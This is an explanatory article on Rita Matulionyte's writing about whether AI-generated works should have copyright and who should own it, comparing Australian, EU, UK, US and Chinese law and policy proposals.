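# Rita Matulionyte on copyright and authorship of AI-generated works

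## Matulionyte's work and the human authorship requirement

Copyright gives the author of a text, picture, piece of music or similar work control over who may copy it, usually until some decades after the author's death. Most copyright statutes rest on the assumption that authors are people. Software that writes and draws challenges that assumption, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone should have rights in its output, who that would be, and whose name should appear on it. Rita Matulionyte, an intellectual property scholar in Sydney, has written on these questions since 2019.

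Matulionyte is an associate professor at Macquarie Law School. Her university profile lists a 2010 doctorate from Freiburg and the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law, research and teaching in Japan, Germany, Lithuania and Australia, and more than 60 articles and book chapters. Besides copyright, she works on explainable AI in healthcare and governments' use of face recognition. She has often written about authorship with others, including Courtney White, a practising lawyer, Jyh-An Lee, a law professor in Hong Kong, and her Macquarie colleagues Paul Formosa and Sarah Bankins. She is an investigator with Formosa and Bankins on a publicly funded project on generative AI and the creative industries, which runs from 2025 to 2028.

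Her main writings on authorship, and on the neighbouring disputes she draws on, are these:

- 2020: "Artificial Intelligence: Painting a Bigger Picture on Copyright Ownership", with White, on Australian law and the ownership of AI-generated works.
- 2021: *Australian court says that AI can be an inventor* (2021), a blog post on what a patent ruling about DABUS, the AI system that Stephen Thaler named as an inventor, could mean for authors.
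- 2022: "Copyright in AI-Generated Works", with Lee, on the lessons of recent patent law for copyright.
- 2023: *Can AI infringe moral rights of authors and should we do anything* about it, on what machine learning does to the moral rights of the authors whose works it uses.
- 2023: *Should AI be attributed as an author of AI-generated works?* (2023), a blog post that starts from the photographer Boris Eldagsen, who won a Sony award with an AI image and turned it down.
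- 2025: "AI is not an Inventor", on the British DABUS case.
- 2025: "Can ChatGPT be an author?", with Formosa, Bankins and Omid Ghasemi, on how people judge authorship and disclosure when a writer has had help from AI.

These writings deal with three questions that are easily confused: whether copyright exists in a work (subsistence), who holds the copyright if it exists (ownership), and whose name goes on the work (credit). The answer to one does not always settle the others. For example, a company normally owns the copyright in a manual that its employee wrote. Nobody owns copyright in *Pride and Prejudice*, but a publisher who left Jane Austen's name off the cover would still mislead readers.

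Much also depends on how far a person shaped the work. In an AI-generated work, people make little or no creative contribution. The Lighthouse's *AI-generated art*, a January 2020 interview with Matulionyte, gives the example of the *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, which Christie's auctioned in 2018. In an AI-assisted work, a person makes the creative contribution and uses AI as an aid, as when an illustrator draws a scene by hand and has a program colour in the sky. The line between the two is not clear. The artists behind the Belamy portrait chose the old paintings that the system learned from and picked which of its pictures to print, which could arguably count as a kind of authorship.

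*Artificial intelligence and copyright ownership*, Macquarie University's notice of the 2020 article, summarizes the article's main claim that Australian law, unlike British law, leaves AI-generated content without copyright and so weakens the incentive to use AI to make new works. The claim about incentives is open to dispute. The legal claim rests largely on two Australian cases.

### The Australian test

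Australia's Copyright Act 1968 does not explicitly state that an author must be human. Lawyers infer the rule from provisions that would make no sense if the author were a machine. For instance, copyright in an unpublished work depends on the author being an Australian citizen or resident (or having a similar link to another country), and its term normally runs from the author's death.

*IceTV v Nine Network* (2009) was about television listings. Nine, a broadcaster, drew up a weekly programme schedule and supplied it to publishers of television guides. IceTV sold an electronic guide by subscription. Its staff had watched television for some weeks to build a template of each channel's usual schedule. They used the template to predict the coming schedule, then corrected the prediction where it differed from the published guides. Nine sued over the times and titles that IceTV had taken from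 those guides.

The High Court found for IceTV. There are very few ways to state when a programme starts, so the times and titles had little originality in their expression, and by taking them IceTV had not taken a substantial part of Nine's schedule. The case matters for AI because the judges said that an original work must originate with an author and come from "independent intellectual effort". AIIA's *Submission on the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), from the Australian technology industry's trade association, cites paragraphs 33 to 36 of the judgment for that phrase and ties the effort to the expression of the work. The court did not need to decide whether Nine's schedule had copyright, since IceTV had conceded that it did. But the judges also cast doubt on an earlier decision, *Desktop Marketing v Telstra* (2002), in which the Full Federal Court had protected telephone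 directories because of the labour and expense of compiling them.

Within a year, the telephone company Telstra went to court over its directories again, when it and its subsidiary Sensis sued rival publishers for copying from the White Pages and Yellow Pages in *Telstra v Phone Directories* (2010). Sensis produced the directories with a database system called Genesis. A large staff recorded, checked and entered customers' details, and Genesis then applied rules to extract and order the entries for each directory. Justice Gordon held that the directories had no copyright, and the Full Federal Court dismissed Telstra's appeal.

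Telstra had a problem of proof, because it could not identify all the supposed authors, but the kind of work they had done was a bigger problem. A directory is a compilation, so its originality has to lie in the selection and arrangement of the entries, and Genesis did both automatically at the last stage. People had collected and tidied the data beforehand, but the judges regarded this as preparation for the work rather than part of making it, however much effort it took. Justice Perram accepted that a person who uses a program to direct or fashion the form of a work can be its author. He contrasted this with an aircraft on autopilot, which he regarded as flying itself.

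Two years later, in *Acohs v Ucorp* (2012), the Full Federal Court reached the same conclusion about source code that a program had assembled for chemical safety sheets. Jani McCutcheon, who teaches law at the University of Western Australia, examined these cases in *The vanishing author in computer-generated works*. She reads them as suggesting that much of what computers produce may have no author in law.

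It is not fully settled how the cases apply to a person typing prompts. AIIA argues that when someone steers an AI system with prompts, selections and edits, so that the output reflects their creative choices, the result is their own expression, just as a photograph is. That fits Perram's remark about directing the form of a work. But the people who wrote the rules Genesis followed also steered its output, in a sense, and that did not make them authors of the directories. A one-line prompt seems closer to Genesis, while repeated rounds of choosing and reworking seem closer to photography, though a court would need evidence of those rounds.

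### The European test

In the European Union a work is original if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". EU directives applied that test only to software, databases and photographs, but the Court of Justice extended it to works in general in *Infopaq* (2009), a case about eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. The Court reasoned that single words are not an author's creation, but that an author can create something by choosing, ordering and combining them.

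*Painer* (2011) developed the test further. The case concerned a school photographer's portraits of Natascha Kampusch, the Austrian kidnapping victim, and the Court held that even a plain portrait photograph leaves room for creation. The photographer chooses the background, pose and lighting before the shot, the framing and angle when taking it, and how to develop the picture afterwards. Through such free and creative choices, the author gives the work a "personal touch". In *Football Dataco* (2012), on fixture lists for English and Scottish football, the Court added that skill and labour do not satisfy the test if rules or technical constraints dictated the result and left no room for creative freedom.

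The Court has not had to state explicitly that only humans can be authors, though it is hard to see whose personality a purely AI-generated work would express. In *Painer*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, concluded that copyright protects only human creations, including those made with a technical aid such as a camera. A municipal court in Prague reached a similar result in 2023 for an image generated with DALL-E. The claimant could not prove that he had written the prompt, and the court did not regard the image as the creation of a natural person.

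The European test puts more weight on choices and less on effort than the Australian one. The difference probably matters little for largely automated output, since under both *Telstra* and *Football Dataco*, labour that does not contribute to original expression does not count. It could matter more for AI-assisted works, where a person may have made a few significant choices with little labour. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules on the transparency of AI systems and their training data, but none on whether an output has copyright.

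### Section 9(3) in the United Kingdom

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. It provides that the author "shall be taken to be the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the ...". Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates where there is no human author. Copyright in such a work lasts fifty years from its making, which is shorter than the term for human authors, and there is no right to be named as its author.

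So the statute designates an author by legal fiction. The courts have given little guidance on whether the user or the company that built the model made the "necessary arrangements" for an image, which is a question of ownership. There is also doubt about whether copyright subsists in such a work at all. The Act protects only original works, and the Court of Appeal confirmed in *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023) that British courts should judge originality by whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation. A work with no human author can hardly pass that test. Section 9(3) therefore either implies a looser standard of originality, which the Act does not state, or protects almost nothing.

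The British government reviewed section 9(3) in 2022 and kept it, then reopened the matter in a consultation that closed in February 2025. This time it favoured removing the protection unless respondents could show that it was beneficial. One response, a *Submission* (2025) held by the University of Auckland, argued instead that Parliament should amend section 9(3) to cover generative AI directly, protecting outputs that show human input such as prompts, but for a shorter time. The government proposed removal in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI. In *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity they train on*, Guy Morrow (2026) described Britain in July 2026 as still gathering evidence with its law unchanged, though his subject was mainly the use of works for training.

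### The United States and China

The United States has the firmest human authorship rule. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system listed as its only author, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v Perlmutter* that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office accepts AI-assisted works to the extent of the human contribution, which may be the person's own text or drawing, their arrangement of AI material or their changes to it. In January 2025 the Office said that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the output.

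In China, the Beijing Internet Court took the opposite view of prompts in *Li v Liu* (2023). It held that a man who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman was the picture's author, because his choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing the first results, showed intellectual input and personal expression. The ruling came from a first-instance court and does not bind other courts, and a court in Zhangjiagang later refused protection to AI images of a children's chair because their maker could not show comparable creative input. Both countries therefore require a human author, but they disagree on how far prompts can establish authorship.

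### The Australian consultation and the 2026 reforms

In October 2025 the Australian Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, set three priorities in a media release, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. One was to "clarify or update" how copyright law applies to material made with AI, and the other two were licensing and cheaper enforcement. She referred all three to her department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*, a standing body of industry groups, rights holders and academics. Matulionyte is one of its individual participants.

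A consultation paper followed, dated October and open for comment until 11 December. According to the law firm Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025), the paper's second part described how AI-generated material may be protected by copyright under the existing Act and sought views on whether Parliament should amend the Act. The paper framed the issue as whether the present position "reflects policy choices" about when to reward skill, labour, intellectual effort and creativity that AI has assisted. It also invited suggestions that would not require legislation. It did not present a rule like section 9(3) as a settled plan.

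The responses show little support for a new right. AIIA wanted the government to confirm, in formal guidance, that the Act already protects works people create with AI tools where there is enough human authorship. The Business Council of Australia's *Copyright and AI submission* recommended against creating new rights in AI-generated outputs. *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), by Copyright Agency, the collecting society for writers and publishers, points out that Australia has no copyright register, so the matter will mostly come up when someone sues for infringement and the defendant argues that the work lacks originality. A court would then look at the evidence of how the person made it. The Agency also expects trouble with publishing contracts, in which authors have to give warranties about their work. All three are interested parties, but none asked for copyright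 in works without a human author.

In 2026 the debate shifted almost entirely to whether AI developers must pay for the works used to train their models. IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*, from around April, records only that the feedback was informing the department's advice to government. In July the Prime Minister announced a mandatory national framework for AI, with legislation planned for early 2027. By October ministers were reportedly considering a safe harbour for developers who pay into a fund or make a set number of deals with rights holders. News/Media Alliance (2026) and other industry groups protested in a letter to the Prime Minister, which cites a September post by Matulionyte on what form the licensing law might take. In a second letter, dated 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) noted that the government had released no legislative text and listed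 the options as statutory licences, extended collective licences and licensing quotas.

None of those options would change who counts as an author. After the July announcement, Morrow still listed computer-generated works and the ownership of AI outputs as unresolved issues. *IceTV* and *Telstra* therefore still govern AI-generated works in Australia in late 2026, much as they did when White and Matulionyte published their article in 2020.

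## Whether AI-generated works should have copyright

Australian law gives no copyright to a work without a human author. In *Artificial Intelligence*, White and Matulionyte (2020) ask whether it should, and then who could own the copyright. They discuss utilitarian and natural rights theories of copyright and refer to the debates in Britain and the United States.

Utilitarians justify copyright by its effects, since authors who can charge for copies have a reason to write and the public gets more books. Natural rights theorists argue that we owe copyright to authors, either for their labour (an idea that goes back to John Locke) or because the work expresses their personality. A program has no personality to express and nobody owes it anything for its labour, so natural rights can at most justify copyright for the people involved with it. The utilitarian argument applies more easily to AI-generated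 works because in principle it depends only on whether the public is better off if someone can own a work, regardless of who or what made it.

In public comments in 2020, Matulionyte put the utilitarian worry first. In the January interview in The Lighthouse, Matulionyte explained how the weaker incentive described by Macquarie University might arise. Anyone can copy or sell a picture that is in the public domain, which may discourage everyone involved, from the programmers who write the system to the artists who work with it. Matulionyte called the UK's rule on computer-generated works "one option to consider" but did not recommend it, and did not claim in any of these statements that every AI-generated work should have copyright.

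### The submission to WIPO

A month after the interview, Matulionyte gave a firmer answer with Niloufer Selvadurai, a professor at Macquarie Law School. They were responding to a request for comments on a list of questions about AI from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. *Response to Issues Paper on Intellectual Property Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (Matulionyte and Selvadurai, 2020) begins with the purpose of copyright. If copyright exists to reward and encourage human creativity, a work should need a substantial element of human action to qualify, but the case for recognizing machine creations is easier to make if the purpose is to allocate resources efficiently.

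Matulionyte and Selvadurai focus on how legislators should respond to new technology in general, and do not argue at length for one purpose over the other. They favour extending existing law where possible, because a new statute for each technology tends to create overlaps and gaps in the law. Copyright law already has principles on authorship and originality, so they think the rules for AI should follow them. They conclude that a work made with AI should have copyright only if its creation involved substantial human input, which they say is consistent with Australian law and strikes the right balance between the competing interests.

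Extending existing law first seems a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't settle what copyright is for. Someone who cares mainly about efficiency could extend existing law the other way, to protect AI-generated works, as Britain did for computer-generated works when it put section 9(3) into an ordinary copyright statute.

WIPO had also asked whether an AI system should have legal personality, as a company does, so that it could hold copyright. Matulionyte and Selvadurai saw no pressing need for this, because the copyright would belong to the people who contributed substantially or to their successors, such as an employer. (The AI-owner rule that Lee and Matulionyte (2022) later discussed covers who holds the rights, if there are any.) They also rejected a sui generis right for works that an AI system makes autonomously. In their view, existing copyright law is adequate once it requires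 a substantial human contribution, though legislators may have to define that contribution better.

The works that go unprotected in Australia are the ones with little human input, and the submission would leave them unprotected, which is hard to reconcile with the worry about incentives. Perhaps the worry was about people who put a lot of effort into working with AI and fear that a court will deny them copyright. The submission would protect those people, but if it is right about Australian law, they already have protection and little to complain about. It is more natural to read the submission as accepting a weaker incentive for largely automated output. Whether that is a real loss depends on how much incentive such output needs.

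### How much incentive AI-generated works need

In *The dubious utilitarian argument for granting copyright in AI-generated works* (2025), Patrick Goold, a law lecturer in London, thinks such works need very little copyright protection. He was responding to a chapter by Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman and to the British government's consultation. He starts by noting that one person's enjoyment of a picture does not use it up. Charging for access therefore shuts out people who could have enjoyed it without depriving anyone else, and economists call this deadweight loss. Society accepts that loss for a film like *Wicked*, which cost $145 million, because the studio would probably not have made it if anyone could copy it for free. For a utilitarian, copyright is justified only if its benefits exceed its harms and no other policy would work better.

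Goold argues that copyright in AI-generated works has the drawbacks of copyright without most of the benefits. He has never painted anything, but has made hundreds of images with the image generator Midjourney. When a work costs almost nothing to make and distribute, its maker has no large investment to recover. For example, he enjoyed the AI image of Pope Francis that went viral in 2023, but would not have paid for a licence or tried to find the owner.

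Goold argues against giving copyright to the companies that build AI systems, just as we do not give the makers of typewriters copyright in novels. If a company's problem is that rivals can copy its technology, a patent addresses that directly, and copyright in the output would be a second costly monopoly with the same aim. He also expects patents and copyright to interact in ways that are hard to predict.

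Generating a picture is cheap, but turning it into something good often is not. A studio that makes an animated film with AI still has to pay for writing, editing and promotion. But such a film would contain plenty of human input, so it would have copyright under the submission's rule anyway. The effect on developers is a better argument for copyright in AI-generated works. A design firm may pay less for an image generator if competitors can freely copy its output, and a patent on the generator does not prevent that copying. Goold's argument does not rule this effect out, but neither he nor the 2020 statements measure it. He admits that he does not know whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and says only that he would bet against it.

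If Goold is right, the choice of purpose matters less than Matulionyte and Selvadurai suggest, since efficiency might also be a reason to leave machine creations in the public domain. That would support their demand for human input but weaken the worry about incentives raised in January.

### Three stages and three pictures

To decide when human input is substantial, Matulionyte and Selvadurai borrow a scheme from AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property. It divides the making of an AI work into three stages:

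1. Data: people select and classify the material that trains the system, or leave some or all of this to the machine.
2. Creation: a person instructs the system as it makes the work, or the system works without such guidance.
3. Checking and delivery: a person checks the final work before it reaches the end user, or nobody does.

Effort on the data alone is not enough for originality. Matulionyte and Selvadurai compare it to *Telstra*, where the people who monitored the directory system applied rules without exercising discretion. Intellectual effort in guiding the creation is enough, and the work clearly qualifies if someone also puts effort into checking the result.

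The rule on data could be harsh on artists such as Refik Anadol and Holly Herndon, who have worked with AI models made for their own artistic purposes. An artist's choice of training material may shape the pictures more than a stranger's one-line prompt does, and it is very different from checking telephone listings. In practice, such an artist will usually guide the output as well, which would bring the work within the test.

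Suppose someone asks an image generator for a drawing of a horse with a hat and uses the first result. Matulionyte used almost exactly this example in 2023 to say that one brief prompt is unlikely to meet the standard. A prompt is an instruction, so the test might protect this picture if read literally, but the instruction has to involve intellectual effort. The user chose the horse and the hat, but not the pose, light or style.

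Now suppose the user describes the breed, the stance, the material of the hat and the angle of the light, and rewrites the prompt forty times until the picture looks right. The test favours copyright here because the user has guided the creation. Chinese courts have protected pictures made in roughly this way. In *Li v Liu*, the user's prompts were a long list of features he wanted and a longer list of features he did not want, and he generated the picture three more times. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which a Hangzhou court protected an image made with over 30 prompts and some Photoshop editing.

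However, the US Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* even though he used more than 600 prompts. The Office was looking for control over the expression, which a user can lack even after a great deal of work, so the number of prompts is weak evidence of authorship. The court in Zhangjiagang reasoned similarly about the children's chair. The designer admitted that she could not reproduce the pictures, which the court took as a sign that the program had made the design decisions. An Australian court would ask whether the effort went into the form of the work, and could plausibly decide either way.

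In a third version, the user types the short prompt, generates 200 horses and keeps one. The submission does not settle this case, because it says that checking strengthens a claim where a person has also guided the creation, but does not consider checking alone or make clear whether choosing counts as checking. Japan's 2024 guidelines, as Elmahjub reports, list selection from multiple outputs as a relevant factor, along with the content of the prompts, the number of attempts and any later human additions. Photographers also often keep one frame out of hundreds, but they made all of those frames. Picking a painting in a gallery does not make someone its author. Selection seems to merit more weight when the choice feeds into the next round of prompting, because the user is then guiding the creation.

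### The scribe and the algorithm

The court in *Telstra* said that a mere scribe is not an author. Matulionyte and Selvadurai use this to support their view of guidance, suggesting that an AI system could be like a scribe who carries out a human author's instructions, in which case the copyright belongs to the human.

A scribe, however, writes down words that someone else has already chosen, while the person who asked for a horse with a hat had chosen almost nothing that we can see in the picture. Elmahjub compares the user to a client who commissions an artist. The client provides the concept and the constraints, and the artist makes the final expressive choices. The painter is normally the author of a commissioned painting. Motoarcă, in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, goes further and argues that if anyone is entitled to the copyright under American authorship law, it is the AI. He still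 prefers the public domain for now, on policy grounds.

Two old English cases that the submission cites are also awkward for the analogy. In *Walter v Lane* (1900), the House of Lords recognised reporters' authorship of the reports they made by taking down Lord Rosebery's speeches. In *Cummins v Bond* (1927), the court held that a medium owned the copyright in a script that she said recorded messages from a spirit. Both courts favoured the person whose skill produced the written text over the supposed source of the words. If the AI system is comparable to the reporter, these rulings do not obviously help the person giving it instructions.

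The analogy works well for dictation software, or for a program that colours a drawing exactly as the illustrator tells it to. Justice Perram asked in *Telstra* whether the person directed or fashioned the form of the work, and that question seems a better guide for the picture made with forty rounds of prompting.

Matulionyte and Selvadurai point out that even if a work fails the test, the underlying algorithm might still have copyright as a computer program or qualify for a patent. This is of little use to anyone who wants rights in the output. Copyright in a program stops people from copying its code, but someone who copies a picture it generated has not copied any code. The rights would also belong to whoever wrote the program, who is often not the person who made the picture. Protecting the algorithm does help with one part of the worry about incentives, since it gives developers some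 protection for what they build.

### The argument for the public domain

Ezieddin Elmahjub, a law professor at Qatar University, argues that raw AI output should not have copyright. He treats the public domain as the default and copyright as an exception that needs a clear public benefit, so the burden of proof falls on those who want protection. He says none of the usual justifications for copyright can meet that burden.

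On the utilitarian theory, the machine needs no incentive, the user may have contributed very little, and developers may already have other ways to earn a return. Copyright in the output also wouldn't compensate the authors whose works trained the model, since it would go to the user. On the labour theory, the user's effort goes into steering a probabilistic system and does not directly determine the expression, so the same prompt can produce quite different pictures. Elmahjub thinks this also defeats the personality theory, because the final form comes from statistical sampling rather than the user's will.

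The argument from chance may exclude too much, since street photographers do not control who walks into the frame, and painters have dripped and thrown paint for decades without losing their claim to authorship. Zachary Cooper, who makes experimental music with AI tools, says in *The AI Authorship Distraction* that much of the enjoyment comes from not knowing what will come out. Authorship seems to depend on how much of the expression a person settled, which is a question of degree. The starting presumption is also open to dispute, because Elmahjub draws it largely from Anglo-American history and the US Constitution, while the continental European tradition begins with the author's bond to the work.

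In practice his position is closer to the submission than it first appears, because he accepts copyright in what a person adds by selecting, arranging or altering AI output. They disagree mainly about prompting. He regards it as influence, while Matulionyte and Selvadurai think it may be enough for authorship. But he wavers a little on this, since he advises creators to keep a record of iterative prompting as evidence of their creativity. It is unclear how that record would help them if prompting could never contribute to authorship.

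### A shorter or separate right

Others want something between full copyright and none. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in New Zealand, argues that AI is more than a tool but not fully creative, because it is derivative and lacks intention. The University of Auckland's *Can AI be truly creative and what does this mean for copyright?* describes his proposal that copyright in AI-generated works should last 50 years from creation, instead of New Zealand's usual term of the author's lifetime plus 50 years. The author would be the person who gives the AI instructions, and courts would weigh the human and machine contributions in more complex cases.

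This would give users more certainty than the submission's test does. But fifty years is a generous term for a work made from a simple prompt, such as a request for a horse with a hat. Yuvaraj agrees that the term is not ideal and could be shorter, but says it reflects the minimum in international treaties.

That may be an argument for a sui generis right. The treaties set minimum terms for authors' works, and their rules generally presuppose a human author. If a work has no author, a country could arguably protect it outside copyright for five years, or for one. The European Union already has such a right for databases, which rewards investment and lasts 15 years. Matulionyte and Selvadurai's general preference for existing law does not fully answer this argument, because a short separate right might do less harm than stretching copyright. Elmahjub has a stronger objection. Even a thin right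 requires people to find owners and negotiate with them, so someone should first show a market failure that justifies it. Goold's argument about cheap creation suggests that showing one would be difficult.

Section 9(3) is an intermediate case. *Artificial Creations* (2020) notes that the British protection, with its shorter term, resembles a neighbouring right, like those of record producers and broadcasters. So the option Matulionyte mentioned in January 2020 has much in common with the separate right she and Selvadurai rejected in February. Other writers on Australia remained interested in changing the law. In *Artificial intelligence and challenges for copyright law* (2021), Kariyawasam looked to Britain and New Zealand for ways to adapt it, and *Copyright law in the age of AI* (2025) calls for legislative reform.

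### Whether the law can draw the line

Any rule that depends on human input needs a way to tell how much is enough. Daniela Simone, then a colleague of Matulionyte's at Macquarie, raised this with WIPO in October 2020. WIPO had defined AI-assisted output as involving "material" human intervention or direction. In *Questioning the AI-Generated/AI-Assisted Distinction*, Simone (2020) objected that "material" could refer to the quantity of the input, its visible effect on the result, or the skill and choice involved. It was also unclear at what stage the input had to come and whether to add up several people's contributions. She recommended keeping the distinction out of legislation for now and interpreting human input broadly.

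"Substantial human input" is vague in the same way, but copyright law has many vague standards, and courts work out what they mean case by case. The three stages at least answer Simone's question about timing, and she agrees with the submission that the law should work from existing principles. Her criticism applies most strongly to a statute that sets the threshold too early.

Cooper's objection is more radical. He thinks that dividing works by their use of AI serves none of the main purposes of copyright, because it discourages a new way of making works and denies rewards to people who are plainly authors. He also thinks that nobody can enforce it. He imagines a group of musicians who play with AI tools, remix the results, re-record parts by hand and save everything in one folder. Months later they want to release some songs, but nobody remembers which parts came from a machine. Requiring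 records would deprive them of their rights for being disorganized, and relying on honesty would reward people who did not disclose their use of AI. *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel, lost part of its US registration after the Copyright Office learned from the author's social media posts that she had used Midjourney.

As a partial solution, Danny Friedmann suggests that AI providers give the copyright office a database of their systems' output to compare with applications. The database would not cover output from models that people run on their own computers, and the check could not be made in Australia, which has no copyright register.

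The musicians would probably do better in an Australian court than Cooper fears. The Copyright Act presumes that the person named as author on a published work is its author unless someone proves otherwise, so they would not have to account for every bass line at the outset. But this presumption favours people who hide their use of AI, which is Cooper's point. He proposes protecting anything that is clearly an original artistic work with an undisputed stated author. This would avoid the audits, but it would also protect the horse with a hat and millions of similar pictures. Cooper accepts that mass production is a problem and suggests that courts would have to rethink how similar two works must be before one infringes the other.

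Governments have not settled the question of proof either. In August 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Law was still asking in its *Public Consultation on AI and IP* (2026) how the law should understand and recognize human contributions to AI-assisted works, and how those contributions should be proved.

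## Who should own the copyright

A country that decides to protect AI-generated works must also decide who owns the copyright. In *Copyright in AI-generated works*, Matulionyte and Lee (2022) address only ownership. They assume that protection is desirable, without taking a side on whether copyright should subsist in such works. One of their main objections to rival rules is that some works would end up in the public domain, and this objection depends on that assumption. Anyone who accepts the requirement of substantial human input in the 2020 submission to WIPO would not see that outcome as a fault.

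They also leave authorship aside and ask only who should first own the copyright. They rule out the AI system, since it has no legal personality and no court has given it copyright. That leaves the system's developer, user and owner.

### The developer

In the High Court case *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), Nova sued the makers of two rivals to Pocket Money, a coin-operated pool game designed by Nova's David Jones (Out-Law News, *Pool games did not infringe the game that inspired them, says court*, 2006). The program assembled each screen from stored images during play, so nobody had drawn the frames one by one. Justice Kitchin applied section 9(3), the British rule on computer-generated works, and held that Jones had made the necessary arrangements because he had devised the look of the elements and the rules for combining them, and had written the program. The player's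 aim and timing changed what appeared on the screen, but Kitchin did not regard this input as artistic: "All he has done is to play the game." Nova still lost, because the rival games did not copy a substantial part of Pocket Money.

Matulionyte and Lee find this plausible for a video game but doubt that it applies to AI. Jones wrote step-by-step instructions, whereas a machine learning system learns patterns from data, so its developers have much less control over any particular output. The people who train the system or supply the data matter too. Users may also have more at stake. Someone playing a pool video game has no use for the frames once the game is over, but a business that generates pictures for its catalogue wants to publish them and stop competitors from doing the same.

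A Chinese court favoured the developer for a different reason. Tencent's program Dreamwriter collected and checked market data and wrote an article on the Shanghai stock market in two minutes, without human involvement. Tencent sued Shanghai Yingxun Technology for republishing it, and Yingxun replied that no human creativity had gone into the article. In December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen ruled for Tencent. It found the article original because of choices people had made beforehand: which data to use and in what format, what would trigger an article, which templates to follow, and how to train the data-checking component. The court treated the article much like a compilation, where the originality lies in selecting and arranging material. An Australian court would probably have decided otherwise, since the rules behind Telstra's directories were also human choices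 made in advance.

Matulionyte and Lee object that this reasoning fits only systems whose output the developers can largely foresee. Dreamwriter followed templates, but the developers of a large neural network often cannot explain why it produced a given sentence, let alone plan it. The case is also weak authority for preferring developers to users, because Tencent was both developer and user, so the court did not have to choose between them.

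### The user

In *Feilin v Baidu*, in April 2019, the Beijing Internet Court considered both the programmers and the user of a legal database as possible authors of its output. Feilin, a law firm, had published an article on court cases in the film and entertainment industry. Baidu argued that the article was only the result of a search in a Wolters Kluwer database. Feilin won because it had added original content of its own. But the court held that the report the database had produced automatically, with its charts of claims, courts, judges and law firms, had no author, because the programmers had not run the search, the user had only typed in keywords, and the database was not a natural person.

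The court then went beyond existing law and said it would be better to give someone rights in such a report than to leave it in the public domain. It preferred the user to the developer, because the developer had already earned its return through licence fees or rights in the software, while the user had started the search and planned to use and circulate the result.

Matulionyte and Lee regard these remarks as at most the judge's personal view of policy, since the remarks did not decide the case and had no basis in Chinese copyright law. They also point out that some users shape the output, while others do almost nothing. Feilin had typed a single keyword, "film", and had invested little in the database, so they doubt that it deserved an exclusive right. A licence from a more legitimate owner would have served it just as well.

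However, they do not really answer the court's point about licence fees. If those fees already repay a developer, they also repay anyone else who owns an AI system and licenses it out. This is a problem for the rule they prefer.

### The owner of the AI system

Under one possible rule, the owner of an AI system owns the rights in its output unless the parties agree otherwise. The idea comes from the British patent litigation over DABUS, an AI system owned by Stephen Thaler. Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, named DABUS as the inventor, and claimed the patents because he owned the machine. The patent office refused, and he appealed to the High Court. In September 2020 Justice Marcus Smith remarked that the owner of a thing generally owns what it produces, as the owner of a fruit tree owns the fruit.

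Matulionyte and Lee read Smith as applying this to DABUS, so that Thaler would own what it produced. This seems wrong, because the Court of Appeal explained in *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021) that Smith accepted the general rule about fruit, held that there was no such rule for patents, and called Thaler's claim hopeless. The lawyer Toby Bond writes in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* that one of Smith's reasons was that fruit and copyright arise automatically, while a patent requires an application. Matulionyte and Lee themselves quote a footnote in which Smith considers what would follow if, "contrary to my conclusion", ownership were enough. A passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *AI and the fight for inventorship* shows that Smith did leave open whether the owner or controller of a machine could claim to be the inventor, but Thaler had not argued that.

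The rule could still be good even if no judge adopted it. Ryan Abbott, who coordinates the DABUS litigation, had long argued for it in patent law. On this view, ownership rewards investment, so the owner need not contribute anything creative. If a company bought DABUS and just let it run, Matulionyte and Lee would give the company the output, as someone who buys a garden with apple trees gets the apples without having planted the trees. They also compare this to an employer owning what its staff produce.

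They claim four advantages for the rule. First, it is more certain, since nobody has to work out whether the developer, the user or a data supplier contributed most. Second, no work goes unowned, whereas a court that looks for a sufficient contribution may find none, as in *Feilin*. Third, there are fewer co-owners. If Google and a musician both contributed enough to a song, each might need the other's permission to license it, but most AI systems belong to one company or to partners who already work together. A text that one company's system writes and another's edits could still have two owners. Fourth, owners have more reason to let others use their systems. The example, borrowed from Abbott, is Watson, which IBM built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and later opened to businesses working on things like financial planning and cancer treatment. IBM would arguably have kept Watson to itself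 if it could not claim copyright in what Watson produced for those businesses.

Two further examples show how the rules differ. In one, an IT company develops a system that writes media articles, then licenses the system to a media company. In the other, a musician spends time getting Google's music system Magenta to generate a song they like.

| Rule | Who owns the articles | Who owns the song |
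|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the output | The IT company | Google |
| The user owns the output | The media company | The musician |
| Anyone who contributed enough owns it | Unclear, perhaps nobody | Perhaps Google and the musician together |
| The AI owner owns it by default | The IT company | Google |
| The AI owner owns it only if they also control the system | Nobody | Nobody |

Matulionyte and Lee admit that their rule seems unreasonable in both cases. The media company would hesitate to use a system if it could not control the articles, and the musician has put in time and effort. Smith had hinted that control might matter as well as ownership, and Thaler had both. But Matulionyte and Lee refuse to add a requirement of control, because once an owner licenses a system to someone else, the owner no longer controls it and the licensee does not own it. Nobody would meet both conditions,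 and the output would fall into the public domain.

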